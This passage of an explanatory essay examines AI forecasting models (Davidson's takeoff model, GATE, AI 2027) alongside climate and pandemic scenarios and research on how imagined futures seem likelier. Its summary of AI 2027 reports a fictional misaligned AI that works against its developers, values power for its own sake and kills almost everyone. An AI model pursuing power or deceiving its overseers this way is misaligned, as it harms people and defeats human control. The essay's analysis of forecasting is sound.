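The critic accepts that this follows in the model but denies that we can infer from it what would happen in the world, where whatever makes takeoff slow may also delay full automation. For example, if companies find it hard to use AI for anything but simple tasks, the gap widens, but AI's work on those tasks may also be unable to make up for a shortage of human researchers on difficult ones. To represent this, the critic widened the gap to 10⁷ and made the research bottleneck more severe, so that automating half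 of the research tasks could multiply research output by at most about 3.5 instead of 8. The critic also removed an option that let developers replace some training with longer thinking. With the training requirement unchanged, takeoff was slower and full automation came later, contrary to Davidson's lesson.

The lesson therefore needs a further premise, that the causes of a slow takeoff are roughly independent of the causes of a late date. The critic calls this a bridging premise, which is a claim, argued for outside the model, that the model works the way the real world does. Moving one slider while holding the others fixed cannot support this premise, because doing so already treats the inputs as independent.

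Bridging premises also matter when deciding which way a model is wrong. Davidson listed things the model left out and how each would bias the result. The critic compares this to multiplying people's number of children by a random number to estimate how many meals they will eat next week, then worrying that the estimate will be too low if they are hungrier than usual. The direction of a model's bias means little without some reason to think the model resembles its subject. The same applies to Hodges's arguments from models that are too kind, because those arguments depend on knowing the direction of the error.

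A similar problem arises if automation creates new tasks that AI cannot do. Davidson suggested that users could allow for this by strengthening the bottlenecks and including the new tasks in the training requirement. But the requirement then depends on which tasks exist when AI becomes capable enough, so a user has to forecast much of the future before entering it. The critic would rather say that the model doesn't apply to such a future.

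None of this shows that Davidson's estimate of three years is wrong. Every forecast needs bridging premises, even one that extends METR's trend in a straight line. Davidson discussed some of his, including the assumption that AI improves continuously as research and computation increase, and he put the probability of a large jump around human level at about 6 percent. The critic's complaint is strongest against general lessons such as "slower takeoff means earlier automation", which people might repeat without the assumptions behind them. Some of the premises are also becoming testable. Measurements of how much AI speeds up research inside companies, like the one Lifland and colleagues used in November 2026, can show whether partial automation helps as much as the model assumes.

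### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which investment pays for computation, computation enables automation, and automation raises economic output, some of which pays for more investment. On its website, users can change inputs such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding chip production quickly and the computation needed for full automation. The model then projects economic growth, consumption, investment and the share of tasks automated over time.

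In Epoch AI's model, according to its documentation, AI automates no additional tasks until effective compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks until all are automated. An imaginary "social planner" decides how much the world invests, aiming to maximise people's consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner can foresee the rewards of automation.

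With the default inputs, the planner immediately spends 20 percent of the world's output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic. According to its announcement, investing 10 percent of world output would be about 50 times the level at the time, so actual investment was about 0.2 percent and the planner's choice is about 100 times that. This is the same kind of failed consistency check as the $800 barrel of oil in the Data Resources model. Epoch AI published the failure along with the model and advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative description of dynamics it thought likely, not as precise quantitative predictions.

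One of those dynamics is growth of 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent a year during automation. Epoch AI tested it by turning on three of the model's optional features together, so that investors were uncertain about AI and undervalued research that benefits others, and workers could not move out of automated tasks. Growth was still explosive around full automation, and it had already reached 12 percent a year when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

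This shows that the result doesn't depend on easy job changes or confident investors. But all the runs assume that AI can eventually do any task, given enough computation and innovation, and much of the result comes from that assumption. GATE also uses the same mechanism as Davidson's 2021 report, in which AI lets an economy build its own workers, so its agreement with that report is weak independent confirmation.

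The economist Ben Golub, reviewing the model for Epoch AI, praised the way it represents hardware, software and bottlenecks, and strongly recommended publication. His main reservation was that the model uses a single fixed number for how much human and AI work depend on each other, when this could change as AI improves. For example, AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. Golub thought many of the model's qualitative results might not hold if the relationship changed, and those are the results Epoch AI asked readers to take seriously. He also wanted more discussion of new tasks, and of taxes and subsidies. He pointed out that research might have harmful side effects that companies ignore, in which case slower development could be better for society.

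In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had nearly the opposite worry. Greenblatt thought GATE made "fatal" assumptions that effectively ignored AI much faster or better than people, including its possible effects on research and on building chip factories. Even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than what Greenblatt considered most likely, and changing the inputs did not seem to fix this. This last point is tentative because the review took only about three hours and Greenblatt had trouble with the website. If it is right, users can't explore one of the main views in the debate with GATE, whatever inputs they choose.

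Epoch AI conceded some of these points in its technical paper, *GATE*, which acknowledges that the set of tasks is simple and fixed, that new tasks could appear, and that the model allows only limited flexibility in how human work, AI and equipment combine. The model also leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which would make growth faster. Epoch AI presented the release as a first step and planned to update it. Golub thought writing down explicit equations was already valuable because it gave people "a starting point to argue about".

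## What part did its models play in the AI 2027 forecast?

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is mainly a story, unlike Davidson's model or GATE. It describes month by month how AI might become far more capable than people during 2027. Its five research supplements cover timelines (when AI will automate coding), takeoff (how fast AI improves after that), computing power, AI's goals, and security. Some supplied material for the story, while others mostly checked what the team already believed, and readers could not easily tell which were which.

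The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI gradually speeds up research during 2026 and becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027. China steals the AI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. AI then takes over the rest of AI research, and within about a year it is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the AI is working against them, and a committee from the company and the government votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the team thought more likely, the company races on and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other ending, a pause of a few months is enough to make AI safe. Lifland told Filan (2026) on episode 50 of the podcast AXRP that the team also tried to write a good ending for a world where a few months would not be enough, but struggled to make one realistic.

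Lifland explained that choosing the most likely event at every step would produce too calm a story, so the team did not simply do that. A dramatic event with a 3 percent chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52 percent.

The team thought 2027, the year in the title, was the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they gave a lot of probability to much later dates. When AI 2027 was published, Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028 (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*).

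### Extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote the timelines supplement with forecasters from FutureSearch. In the first of its two methods, they extend METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, then allow for several other factors.

| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Present horizon at 80% success | 15 minutes | METR's measurement of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
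| Present doubling time | 4.5 months | Judgement, after weighing trends of 2.5 to 7 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Chance that doublings get faster | 45% (Lifland) or 40% (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Time to make the coder fast and cheap enough | 4 months | Price trends, adjusted by judgement |
| How much a superhuman coder speeds up algorithmic progress | 8.5 times (Lifland) or 5.5 times (Jurkovic) | Surveys and rough calculations |
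| Companies' lead over their public models | 1.2 months | Judgement |

Only the 15 minutes is a plain measurement. Lifland first estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 6 months on real work. He raised this to 10 years for METR's tasks, partly because they come with clearer feedback than real work, and partly because the people METR timed were not the best in the world and often didn't know the code. If the horizon doubles steadily every 4.5 months, this twentyfold increase adds about 19 months to the forecast.

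The central values give the following times from early 2025, before any allowance for cost, speed or AI's help with research.

| Growth | 1.5-month horizon needed | 10-year horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 29 months | 37 months |

With Lifland's threshold, the assumption about growth changes the answer by three years. Yet he told Filan that the team picked the 10 percent more or less because it seemed "roughly reasonable".

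The program ran the calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen. It also shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up research. The critic titotal tested this adjustment by running it backwards from 2025. The result implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster than in 2022. This was inconsistent with an estimate by Jurkovic, one of the model's builders, that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster.

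Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the failure to a bug. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the program was using a speed-up of 3.06 when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this alone made the median 9 months later. All the corrections together, which included those prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small ones from the team, moved Lifland's median from this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30 percent.

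### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second method. In it, the forecasters first estimated when AI would "saturate" METR's RE-Bench by scoring 1.5, which they thought was about what the best human could achieve. The best AI at the time scored about 0.6. They then estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that does well on a benchmark to one that can do the real job. The table gives their median estimate for each gap between the two, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

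| What AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Working in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Doing an AI company's specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Becoming 30 times faster and cheaper | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
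| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch, before allowing for AI speeding up research. Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for the growth of time horizons and falling costs than for the other gaps, which they said they estimated "much less rigorously".

For the feedback gap, for example, Lifland first guessed that removing repeated automatic scoring would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He then guessed that the whole gap was 2 to 10 times as large, and that 10 to 50 percent of it would remain once AI could handle huge coding projects. An AI model, o3-mini, combined these guesses into a range of 0.8 to 45 months, which Lifland kept because it seemed roughly right. If it had seemed wrong, he would presumably have changed one of the guesses.

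The date for saturating RE-Bench caused more argument. Lifland and Jurkovic published a graph of a logistic curve fitted to the record scores, with an assumed ceiling of about 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 "sometime in 2026". But the simulation did not use the curve, and titotal, who read the code, found no function that used the RE-Bench scores. Instead, each forecaster entered by hand a range of dates with an 80 percent chance of containing the true one. Lifland and FutureSearch chose September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic chose August 2025 to November 2026.

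titotal at first accused the forecasters of leaving these ranges out of their write-up, then withdrew the accusation because a table did include them. The remaining complaint was that readers would naturally assume the curve fed into the simulation. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that this should have been clearer. But they pointed out that the forecasters had published different dates, which could not have happened if the curve had supplied them. They also defended overruling the curve, which Lifland thought left out too much uncertainty.

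Lifland and Jurkovic had given another reason in the supplement, that the curve was probably a little too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025. That is a reason to choose later dates, and Lifland's median was later than the curve's. But according to titotal, Jurkovic's most likely date was in mid to late 2025, before the curve's main range began, so the published reason doesn't explain Jurkovic's dates.

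The forecasters reasonably chose not to rely on a curve with a guessed ceiling. titotal noted that with a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never have reached 1.5. But once they set it aside, the RE-Bench data influenced the forecast only indirectly. Lifland and Kokotajlo largely agreed with titotal that this step had little point. It was partly left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time-horizon report, and they removed it from the next version.

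This method gave medians of 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The forecasters then adjusted for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics and the economy, and arrived at medians of 2030, 2028 and 2033. They did not publish a calculation for this adjustment.

### Which came first, the date or the model?

The date came before the published model. Lifland wrote the first draft of the story in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and the team set it in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Kokotajlo thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that a few more tenfold increases in training on such tasks might be enough. He also couldn't find a benchmark whose trend would take much longer than that to reach its maximum.

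In June 2025, people on the forum LessWrong argued about what the models had been for. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought the team had started with general arguments that AI might soon be very important, written scenarios that seemed to follow from them, and checked whether the scenarios were coherent and plausible. He described the timelines supplement as a sanity check that the team's worldview was "not in obvious contradiction to reasonable assumptions about economic growth", though this description is loose because the supplement is about AI's abilities, not the economy. Habryka doubted that more than a few people on the project had come to their beliefs by fitting curves, but he was not speaking for the team.

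Kokotajlo talked to Lifland to work out what had happened, then replied that Habryka's description was "somewhat accurate" but understated the models' role. The team had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, editing each in response to the other. Kokotajlo had based his original median partly on a crude version of the benchmarks-and-gaps model. Later modelling, along with some new evidence, led him to move it from 2027 to 2028. The team considered setting the story a year later too, but decided that this would take a lot of work without changing the implications. Kokotajlo added that they would have rewritten it if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

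Lifland's account in 2026 was closer to Habryka's. He told Filan that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning", though they had informed the story a little. But he also said his median for broadly superhuman AI had moved from the mid-2030s to about 2031 after he worked on the simple timelines forecast and METR published its trend. Both men therefore remember the modelling changing their minds, and in opposite directions, which suggests they were not using it only to confirm their existing views. It is harder to say how much of the change came from the model and how much from METR's data.

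In one case the team clearly worked backwards from the date. A graph beside the story, explaining why a superhuman coder might arrive in early 2027, showed time horizons rising along a smooth curve that did not come from the timelines model. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain that the team meant each doubling to take 15 percent less time than the last, instead of the model's 10 percent. They chose 15 percent so that the curve would reach the necessary horizon at roughly the right time. This amounts to putting a date into the time-horizon equation and solving for the growth rate. A bug also made the plotted curve differ from the intended one. When they later compared the plotted curve with runs of the real model that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, it lay at the edge of those runs' range.

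Many readers seem to have assumed that the models produced the story. One commenter reported that most people they talked to outside AI research were "extremely surprised" to learn otherwise. On the front page of *AI 2027*, the team called the story their "best guess" and said that trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback had informed it. "Informed" is accurate, but the mistake is easy to make because the word could describe either a calculation that produced the date or one that the team did afterwards.

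### Is a tuned model still evidence?

Lifland's main defence was that nobody can forecast advanced AI without intuitive estimates. A forecaster who leaves out everything that lacks good data will leave out things that matter, such as AI's effect on research. Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that modelling plus intuition is better than intuition alone, and that publishing a model lets other people find its mistakes. The team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for finding mistakes in theirs. It also maintained that superhuman coders by the end of 2027 were a serious possibility. That question is still open, although Lifland and colleagues estimated in 2026 that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

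The bug in the research speed-up is good evidence for the value of publishing, because nobody could have found it if Lifland had announced only a median. But it also shows how little outside testing the model had received. Lifland estimated that the timelines model got about 5 percent as much effort as the story, and thought almost none of the story's many reviewers had looked at the write-up.

A critic on LessWrong was not satisfied with this defence. The critic argued that when forecasters with good track records find functions that match their intuitions, this is "a completely different kind of evidence" from a straightforward extrapolation that they expect to continue. Such functions are mainly evidence of what the forecasters think. The critic had given some weight to the forecasters' intuitions and almost none to the technical analysis, but would have been disappointed to take the graphs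 for plain extrapolations and later learn that the functions had been chosen to match intuitions.

Lifland mostly agreed. He said he had tried not to tune the parameters to fit his existing beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also said the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast, but he still thought METR's data gave it some empirical support. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. They have also added a warning to the supplement that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

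The critic's example of better evidence was METR's trend, extended until AI can complete a year-long project. Habryka replied that even this needs many assumptions, because METR's tasks are unusually well specified, and a set of tasks in forecasting, writing or graphic design would give a very different curve. That is true, but METR measured its trend without knowing what date the AI 2027 model would produce, so a reader who distrusts the forecasters' intuitions can still use it as evidence.

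The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly sided with the team in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He thought titotal held the model to the standards of physics, and that most other forecasts would do worse under the same scrutiny. But he agreed that the forecasters had treated too many inputs as certain, and added that more uncertainty would make both faster and slower progress more likely. His comparison is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't settle how much to believe the result, because even the best available model can be weak evidence.

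### What each supplement did

The compute supplement helped generate the forecast. Romeo Dean, who worked on the project part-time, forecast how much computing power AI companies would have, and the team put the results directly into the story. The first version dates from early 2024. Lifland told Filan that these numbers were fairly easy to adjust later, because small changes rarely affected the plot.

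The supplement on AI's goals also generated part of the story. The team didn't know what a misaligned AI would want, so they wrote down several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. In the story, AI comes to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power and knowledge, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this about a 10 or 20 percent chance, so even this part of the story probably wouldn't happen.

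According to Kokotajlo, the security supplement confirmed that China would probably be able to steal the weights and informed decisions about details such as cyberattacks, but it didn't lead to large changes.

The takeoff supplement also did both, though the team is less sure of the proportions. For each milestone after the superhuman coder, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it without AI, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. Lifland gave a rough example from memory. If humans would need 3 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and the coder makes research 5 times as fast, the step takes 3/5 of a year, or about 7 months. The speed-up estimates came partly from surveys, while the human times were rougher guesses based on Kokotajlo's ideas.

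This work helped the team choose which milestones to include, how to space them and how much each would speed up research. Kokotajlo said they mostly used the takeoff model as a sanity check, and that an early version might have changed the story significantly, but they could not remember whether it had. The team had used a simplified version of Davidson's model in an earlier practice scenario, which they abandoned.

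The timelines supplement was mainly a check on the story's date by the time the team published it, although a crude earlier version had helped to produce that date. The check moved Kokotajlo's median by a year and could in principle have forced a rewrite, but it was lenient. The two methods gave medians anywhere from 2027 to 2032, depending on whose inputs the program used, and every version had 2027 as one of the most likely years. Even after corrections moved Lifland's median from the first method to late 2029, the team continued to call 2027 plausible. A story set in 2028 or 2029 would probably have passed too, so the model gave readers little reason to prefer 2027 to the years just after it.

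## What happens when a possible future is read as a prediction?

People who read a possible future as a prediction may plan for conditions that never occur, and others may then call the research behind that future a failure. Both have happened with a climate pathway called RCP8.5. Researchers chose it to represent very high emissions, but for years many studies presented it as where the world was heading.

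### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists began preparing a new set of emissions scenarios in 2005. In earlier rounds, economists and energy modellers had first described a future society and calculated its emissions, which climate modellers then used as their starting point. To save years of waiting, the scientists this time picked four pathways from the hundreds already published, gave them to the climate modellers at once, and left others to work out later what kind of society could produce each one. The number in a pathway's name is its forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre.

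The scenario in *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) combined a large population with slow income growth, modest technological progress and no climate policy. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), its emissions were higher than those in about 90% of the no-policy scenarios available at the time. Climate modellers liked it because a large forcing produces changes that stand out from natural variability. For that purpose, it hardly mattered whether emissions would really rise so far.

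Researchers who wanted to estimate the damage from climate change needed a future without climate policies. RCP8.5 was their only option, because the other three pathways all included such policies, as Pielke (2026) explains in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*. The designers had warned against comparing RCP8.5 with the other pathways to measure the effect of policy, because each pathway came from a different model with its own assumptions about population and the economy. The other three models couldn't reach 8.5 watts with any inputs. The 2018 US National Climate Assessment nevertheless treated RCP8.5 as the reference case and RCP4.5 as successful policy. So did a study of South Korea, *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, which describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue.

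Readers weren't solely to blame. According to Kummer (2015), Riahi and colleagues had called the pathway "a relatively conservative business as usual case". Detlef van Vuuren, a leading scenario developer, told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), for *Factcheck*, that it was always meant as a low-probability, high-risk scenario, which would have been hard to guess from the earlier phrase alone.

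Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters brought the problem to wide attention in 2020 with a *Nature* commentary, *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*. They asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one, and argued that falling clean-energy costs and flat coal use made RCP8.5 less plausible every year. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, Pielke and Ritchie (2021) used Google Scholar to count more than 8,500 papers from the start of 2020 to mid-June 2021 that used what they considered implausible no-policy scenarios. Almost 7,200 used RCP8.5 and nearly 1,500 used its successor, SSP5-8.5. Pielke has since counted about 7,500 RCP8.5 papers from the start of 2025 to May 2026.

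Pielke and Ritchie's evidence that RCP8.5 dominated research is strong, but the counts don't show in what share of the papers researchers misread it. Some researchers used the scenario properly, to find out what very high emissions would do, and described it that way.

Reading a possible future as a prediction can substantially change a result. Hausfather and colleagues expect about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Policy and cheaper clean energy have already prevented 1.7°C of warming if the comparison is RCP8.5, but 0.7°C if it is the average no-policy scenario, which gives about 3.5°C. Nobody knows what would have happened without these changes, but the average is easier to defend as a comparison than RCP8.5, which is at the 90th percentile of no-policy scenarios.

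### The case for keeping RCP8.5

Some prominent scientists thought the old description was fine. Pielke's *Neither Desirable, nor Possible* quotes a reply from Chris Field, who had co-chaired part of an assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote that calling RCP8.5 a "business-as-usual" pathway with no climate policies "remains 100% accurate". The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the phrase but thought doing so was "not very substantive" (*BAU wow wow*, 2020).

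The dispute is partly about what "business as usual" means. The term can mean any future without climate policy, which includes RCP8.5, or the future to expect if nobody changes course, which RCP8.5 never was. The choice of meaning matters, as the gap between 1.7°C and 0.7°C shows. In 2022 the IPCC agreed with the critics. *RCP-8.5* quotes its conclusion that such scenarios help to explore high-end risks but should not be presented as typical business-as-usual projections.

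Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 on different grounds. According to Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, they found that the pathway had matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1 percent. They also thought it the best match for current and announced policies until 2050, the period that matters for most planning. The first finding is a weak reason to trust the pathway, because a running total changes slowly and can hide a recent slowdown. Annual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but McSweeney and colleagues report that they have been closer to RCP4.5 over the past decade. The claim about 2050 was a forecast, so it needed more support than the past match.

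In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". Their new "High" scenario, with emissions "as high as plausible", leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100. A month later, President Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission, and it hadn't developed the high-emissions pathway. Trump also mistook a scenario for a forecast, as had the researchers who used RCP8.5 as one. If emissions turn out lower than in a scenario chosen to explore very high emissions, that disproves only the claim that the scenario was the expected future.

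### Would probabilities have helped?

The IPCC had considered this danger before it published an earlier set of scenarios in 2000. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted to give each scenario a probability, because otherwise policy analysts would have to work out the implied probabilities for themselves. Other scientists replied that nobody can estimate how likely a particular society is a century ahead, and that assigning probabilities would give the impression that someone could. The IPCC sided with them and published no probabilities. It emphasised four scenarios, an even number, so that nobody would take the middle one for the best guess.

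The use of RCP8.5 supports Schneider's prediction about users. They needed a likely future, and because nobody gave them one, many chose the pathway that seemed to fit. Researchers can now estimate some probabilities. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* puts the chance that emissions in 2100 will exceed those of SSP5-8.5 well below 1 percent.

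Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, because estimating them takes subjective judgements that many of their colleagues don't share. Yet they define "plausible" as having a non-negligible likelihood, which they accept is also a subjective judgement. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the ones in between. This gives readers a ranking of likelihood that users of RCP8.5 didn't have.

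### Scenarios for a pandemic

From its start in December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub kept projections of possible futures separate from predictions. In each round, several modelling teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths some months ahead under a shared set of scenarios. There were usually four, formed by combining two uncertainties, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less infectious variant. A different project, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, produced short-term forecasts of what would actually happen.

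A conditional projection can differ greatly from a forecast. Suppose teams give a hospital surge an 80 percent chance if a new variant arrives and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't, and the variant has a 10 percent chance of arriving. Then

probability of a surge = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

Suppose a harmful event has an 80 percent chance of happening if a scenario occurs and a 5 percent chance if it doesn't, and the scenario has a 10 percent chance of occurring. The overall chance of the event is then 12.5 percent, so a reader who takes the 80 percent for a forecast overestimates the danger more than sixfold. The scenario modellers can supply the 80 and 5 percent figures, but the probability of the scenario has to come from another source.

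In 2023, Emily Howerton and colleagues evaluated the project in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty*. The teams had produced nearly 1.8 million national and state projections. Comparing all of them with what happened would have been unfair, because at most one scenario in a round could come close to reality. The researchers therefore first compared each scenario's assumptions with events, then judged the projections over the periods when the assumptions had held.

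The scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unanticipated new variants invalidated their assumptions. While the assumptions held, the combined projection was consistently more reliable than any single model. The researchers produced it by averaging the teams' whole probability distributions, so disagreement between teams widened the projected range. These ranges contained the true figure about as often as they should have.

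This is good evidence that experts can make useful conditional projections for a few months. Deciding which scenario came closest takes some judgement, but the assumptions were on record before the outcome. Doing the same for a pathway to 2100 would be much harder. The evaluation also doesn't show whether officials and journalists read the scenarios correctly. It does show that researchers can tell a wrong assumption from a bad model if the modellers state their conditions clearly.

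### Why imagined futures seem more likely

Labels have to counter people's tendency to think an event more likely after imagining it, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that each group then rated the candidate it had imagined winning as more likely to win than the other group did. A second experiment, about a college football team's coming season, had similar results.

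*Social Explanation and Social Expectation* (Lee Ross and colleagues, 1977) describes an experiment closer to the problem of labelling. Participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a run for political office, might have happened. They then judged that event more likely, even when the researchers had told them from the start that it was hypothetical.

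Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and argued that people explain or imagine an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true. On this account, they then interpret the evidence as if the outcome were true and look for more evidence that fits, and they don't fully undo this when they later judge how likely the outcome is. Considering a different outcome can weaken the effect.

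Imagining an outcome can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. Imagining concrete symptoms, such as headaches, raised the students' estimates of their own risk, while trying to imagine vague, hard-to-picture symptoms lowered them. A story about AI that is easy to follow should therefore influence readers more than a confusing one, regardless of the quality of the forecast behind it.

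Detail makes a story easier to picture, but every added detail is another thing that can turn out wrong. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe a test on 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of that suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension, because it can't happen without the suspension. Yet the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension and 0.47 percent for the combination.

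The same paper contains the better-known "Linda problem", in which 85 percent of students judged an outspoken philosophy graduate more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That percentage is less robust. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2010) found a much lower rate, which fell to about a third when they paid participants a little for correct answers and fell further when participants could talk to one another. But people judging Linda could compare the two statements, whereas each forecaster in 1982 saw only one version, as does someone who reads a single detailed scenario.

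A long story can be improbable even if each step seems likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has a 90 percent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about a 35 percent chance. At 80 percent per step, the chance falls to about 11 percent.

Experts make this mistake too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes scenario exercises in which specialists worked through different futures for Canada and Japan. The more detail they added to each future, the more probable it seemed, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 percent. Tetlock had expected the exercises to help by making experts less sure of one favourite outcome. The most open-minded experts, who usually forecast best, were the most affected because they could find something plausible in almost every story.

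### How AI scenarios describe themselves

One of AI 2027's authors later said that, at publication, the team's "best guess" had been roughly their own 80th-percentile prediction for speed, which means about a one in five chance of progress that fast or faster. A newcomer would have learned more from that number than from the phrase "best guess".

The same author had hesitated to add more disclaimers, in case readers dismissed work the author considered among the best available. A critic told the author that more disclaimers wouldn't have helped, because the charts and long research supplements made guesses look like precise academic results. The experiment with hypothetical case histories offers some support for this view, since its participants knew the events were invented and still found them more likely.

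In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Jessica discussed the scenario with Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society. Huang objected to a graph that showed one definite line with an uncertainty so wide it could have covered the whole plot, and asked why forecasters who were that unsure would focus readers on that line. Jessica added that with so little data, being consistent with a trend "doesn't really mean much". Huang's larger complaint was that the story unfolds as if nobody could change it. A friend of Huang's who works in AI safety had found the story depressing.

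Kokotajlo had answered some of this. According to Huang, he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that the story would have that much influence. He thought policy recommendations, which would come later, would make more sense to people who had seen where AI was heading by default.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes its scenarios as "not predictive". The team chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI will speed up AI research at least threefold and whether many countries will sign a binding safety agreement. These have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, often by ruling out a pair of answers. For example, they thought an all-out AI race between the United States and China unrealistic without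 automated AI research. Ruling out one such pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations. They then sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups.

The method makes CFG's label believable, because readers get several futures and can see how the team chose them, but they can't infer a future's probability from its presence in the set. The team left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, explaining that these were less useful for policy but not unlikely. A reader who noticed that such models always lead to large-scale misuse in the set might easily conclude that they nearly always would in reality.

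In 2026 the AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Experts learn how to make AI safe, people begin to trust it, and in 2040 humanity hands control of the world to AI.

The group had paid a consultant to criticise drafts and then asked the consultant to make the remaining objections public. The consultant called AI 2040 an "optimistic forecast" rather than a prediction or a set of recommendations. The format shows well how the parts of a desirable future might fit together, but readers can't easily tell whether the authors want an event, merely accept it, or included it for realism. The handover is the clearest example, since it might be the best future the authors can imagine or only the best they think politicians would allow. The consultant had advised removing every date after the agreement and feared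 that many people would hear only that the authors recommend giving AI power by 2040.

One commenter replied that the scenario's appendices discuss which policies are plausible and which are desirable. That helps people who read the appendices, but many more people see the title. Another commenter thought the scenario was too improbable to be worth considering because so much had to go right. That objection is fair if the scenario is a forecast, but weaker if it is a proposal.

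### Do vivid scenarios help people prepare?

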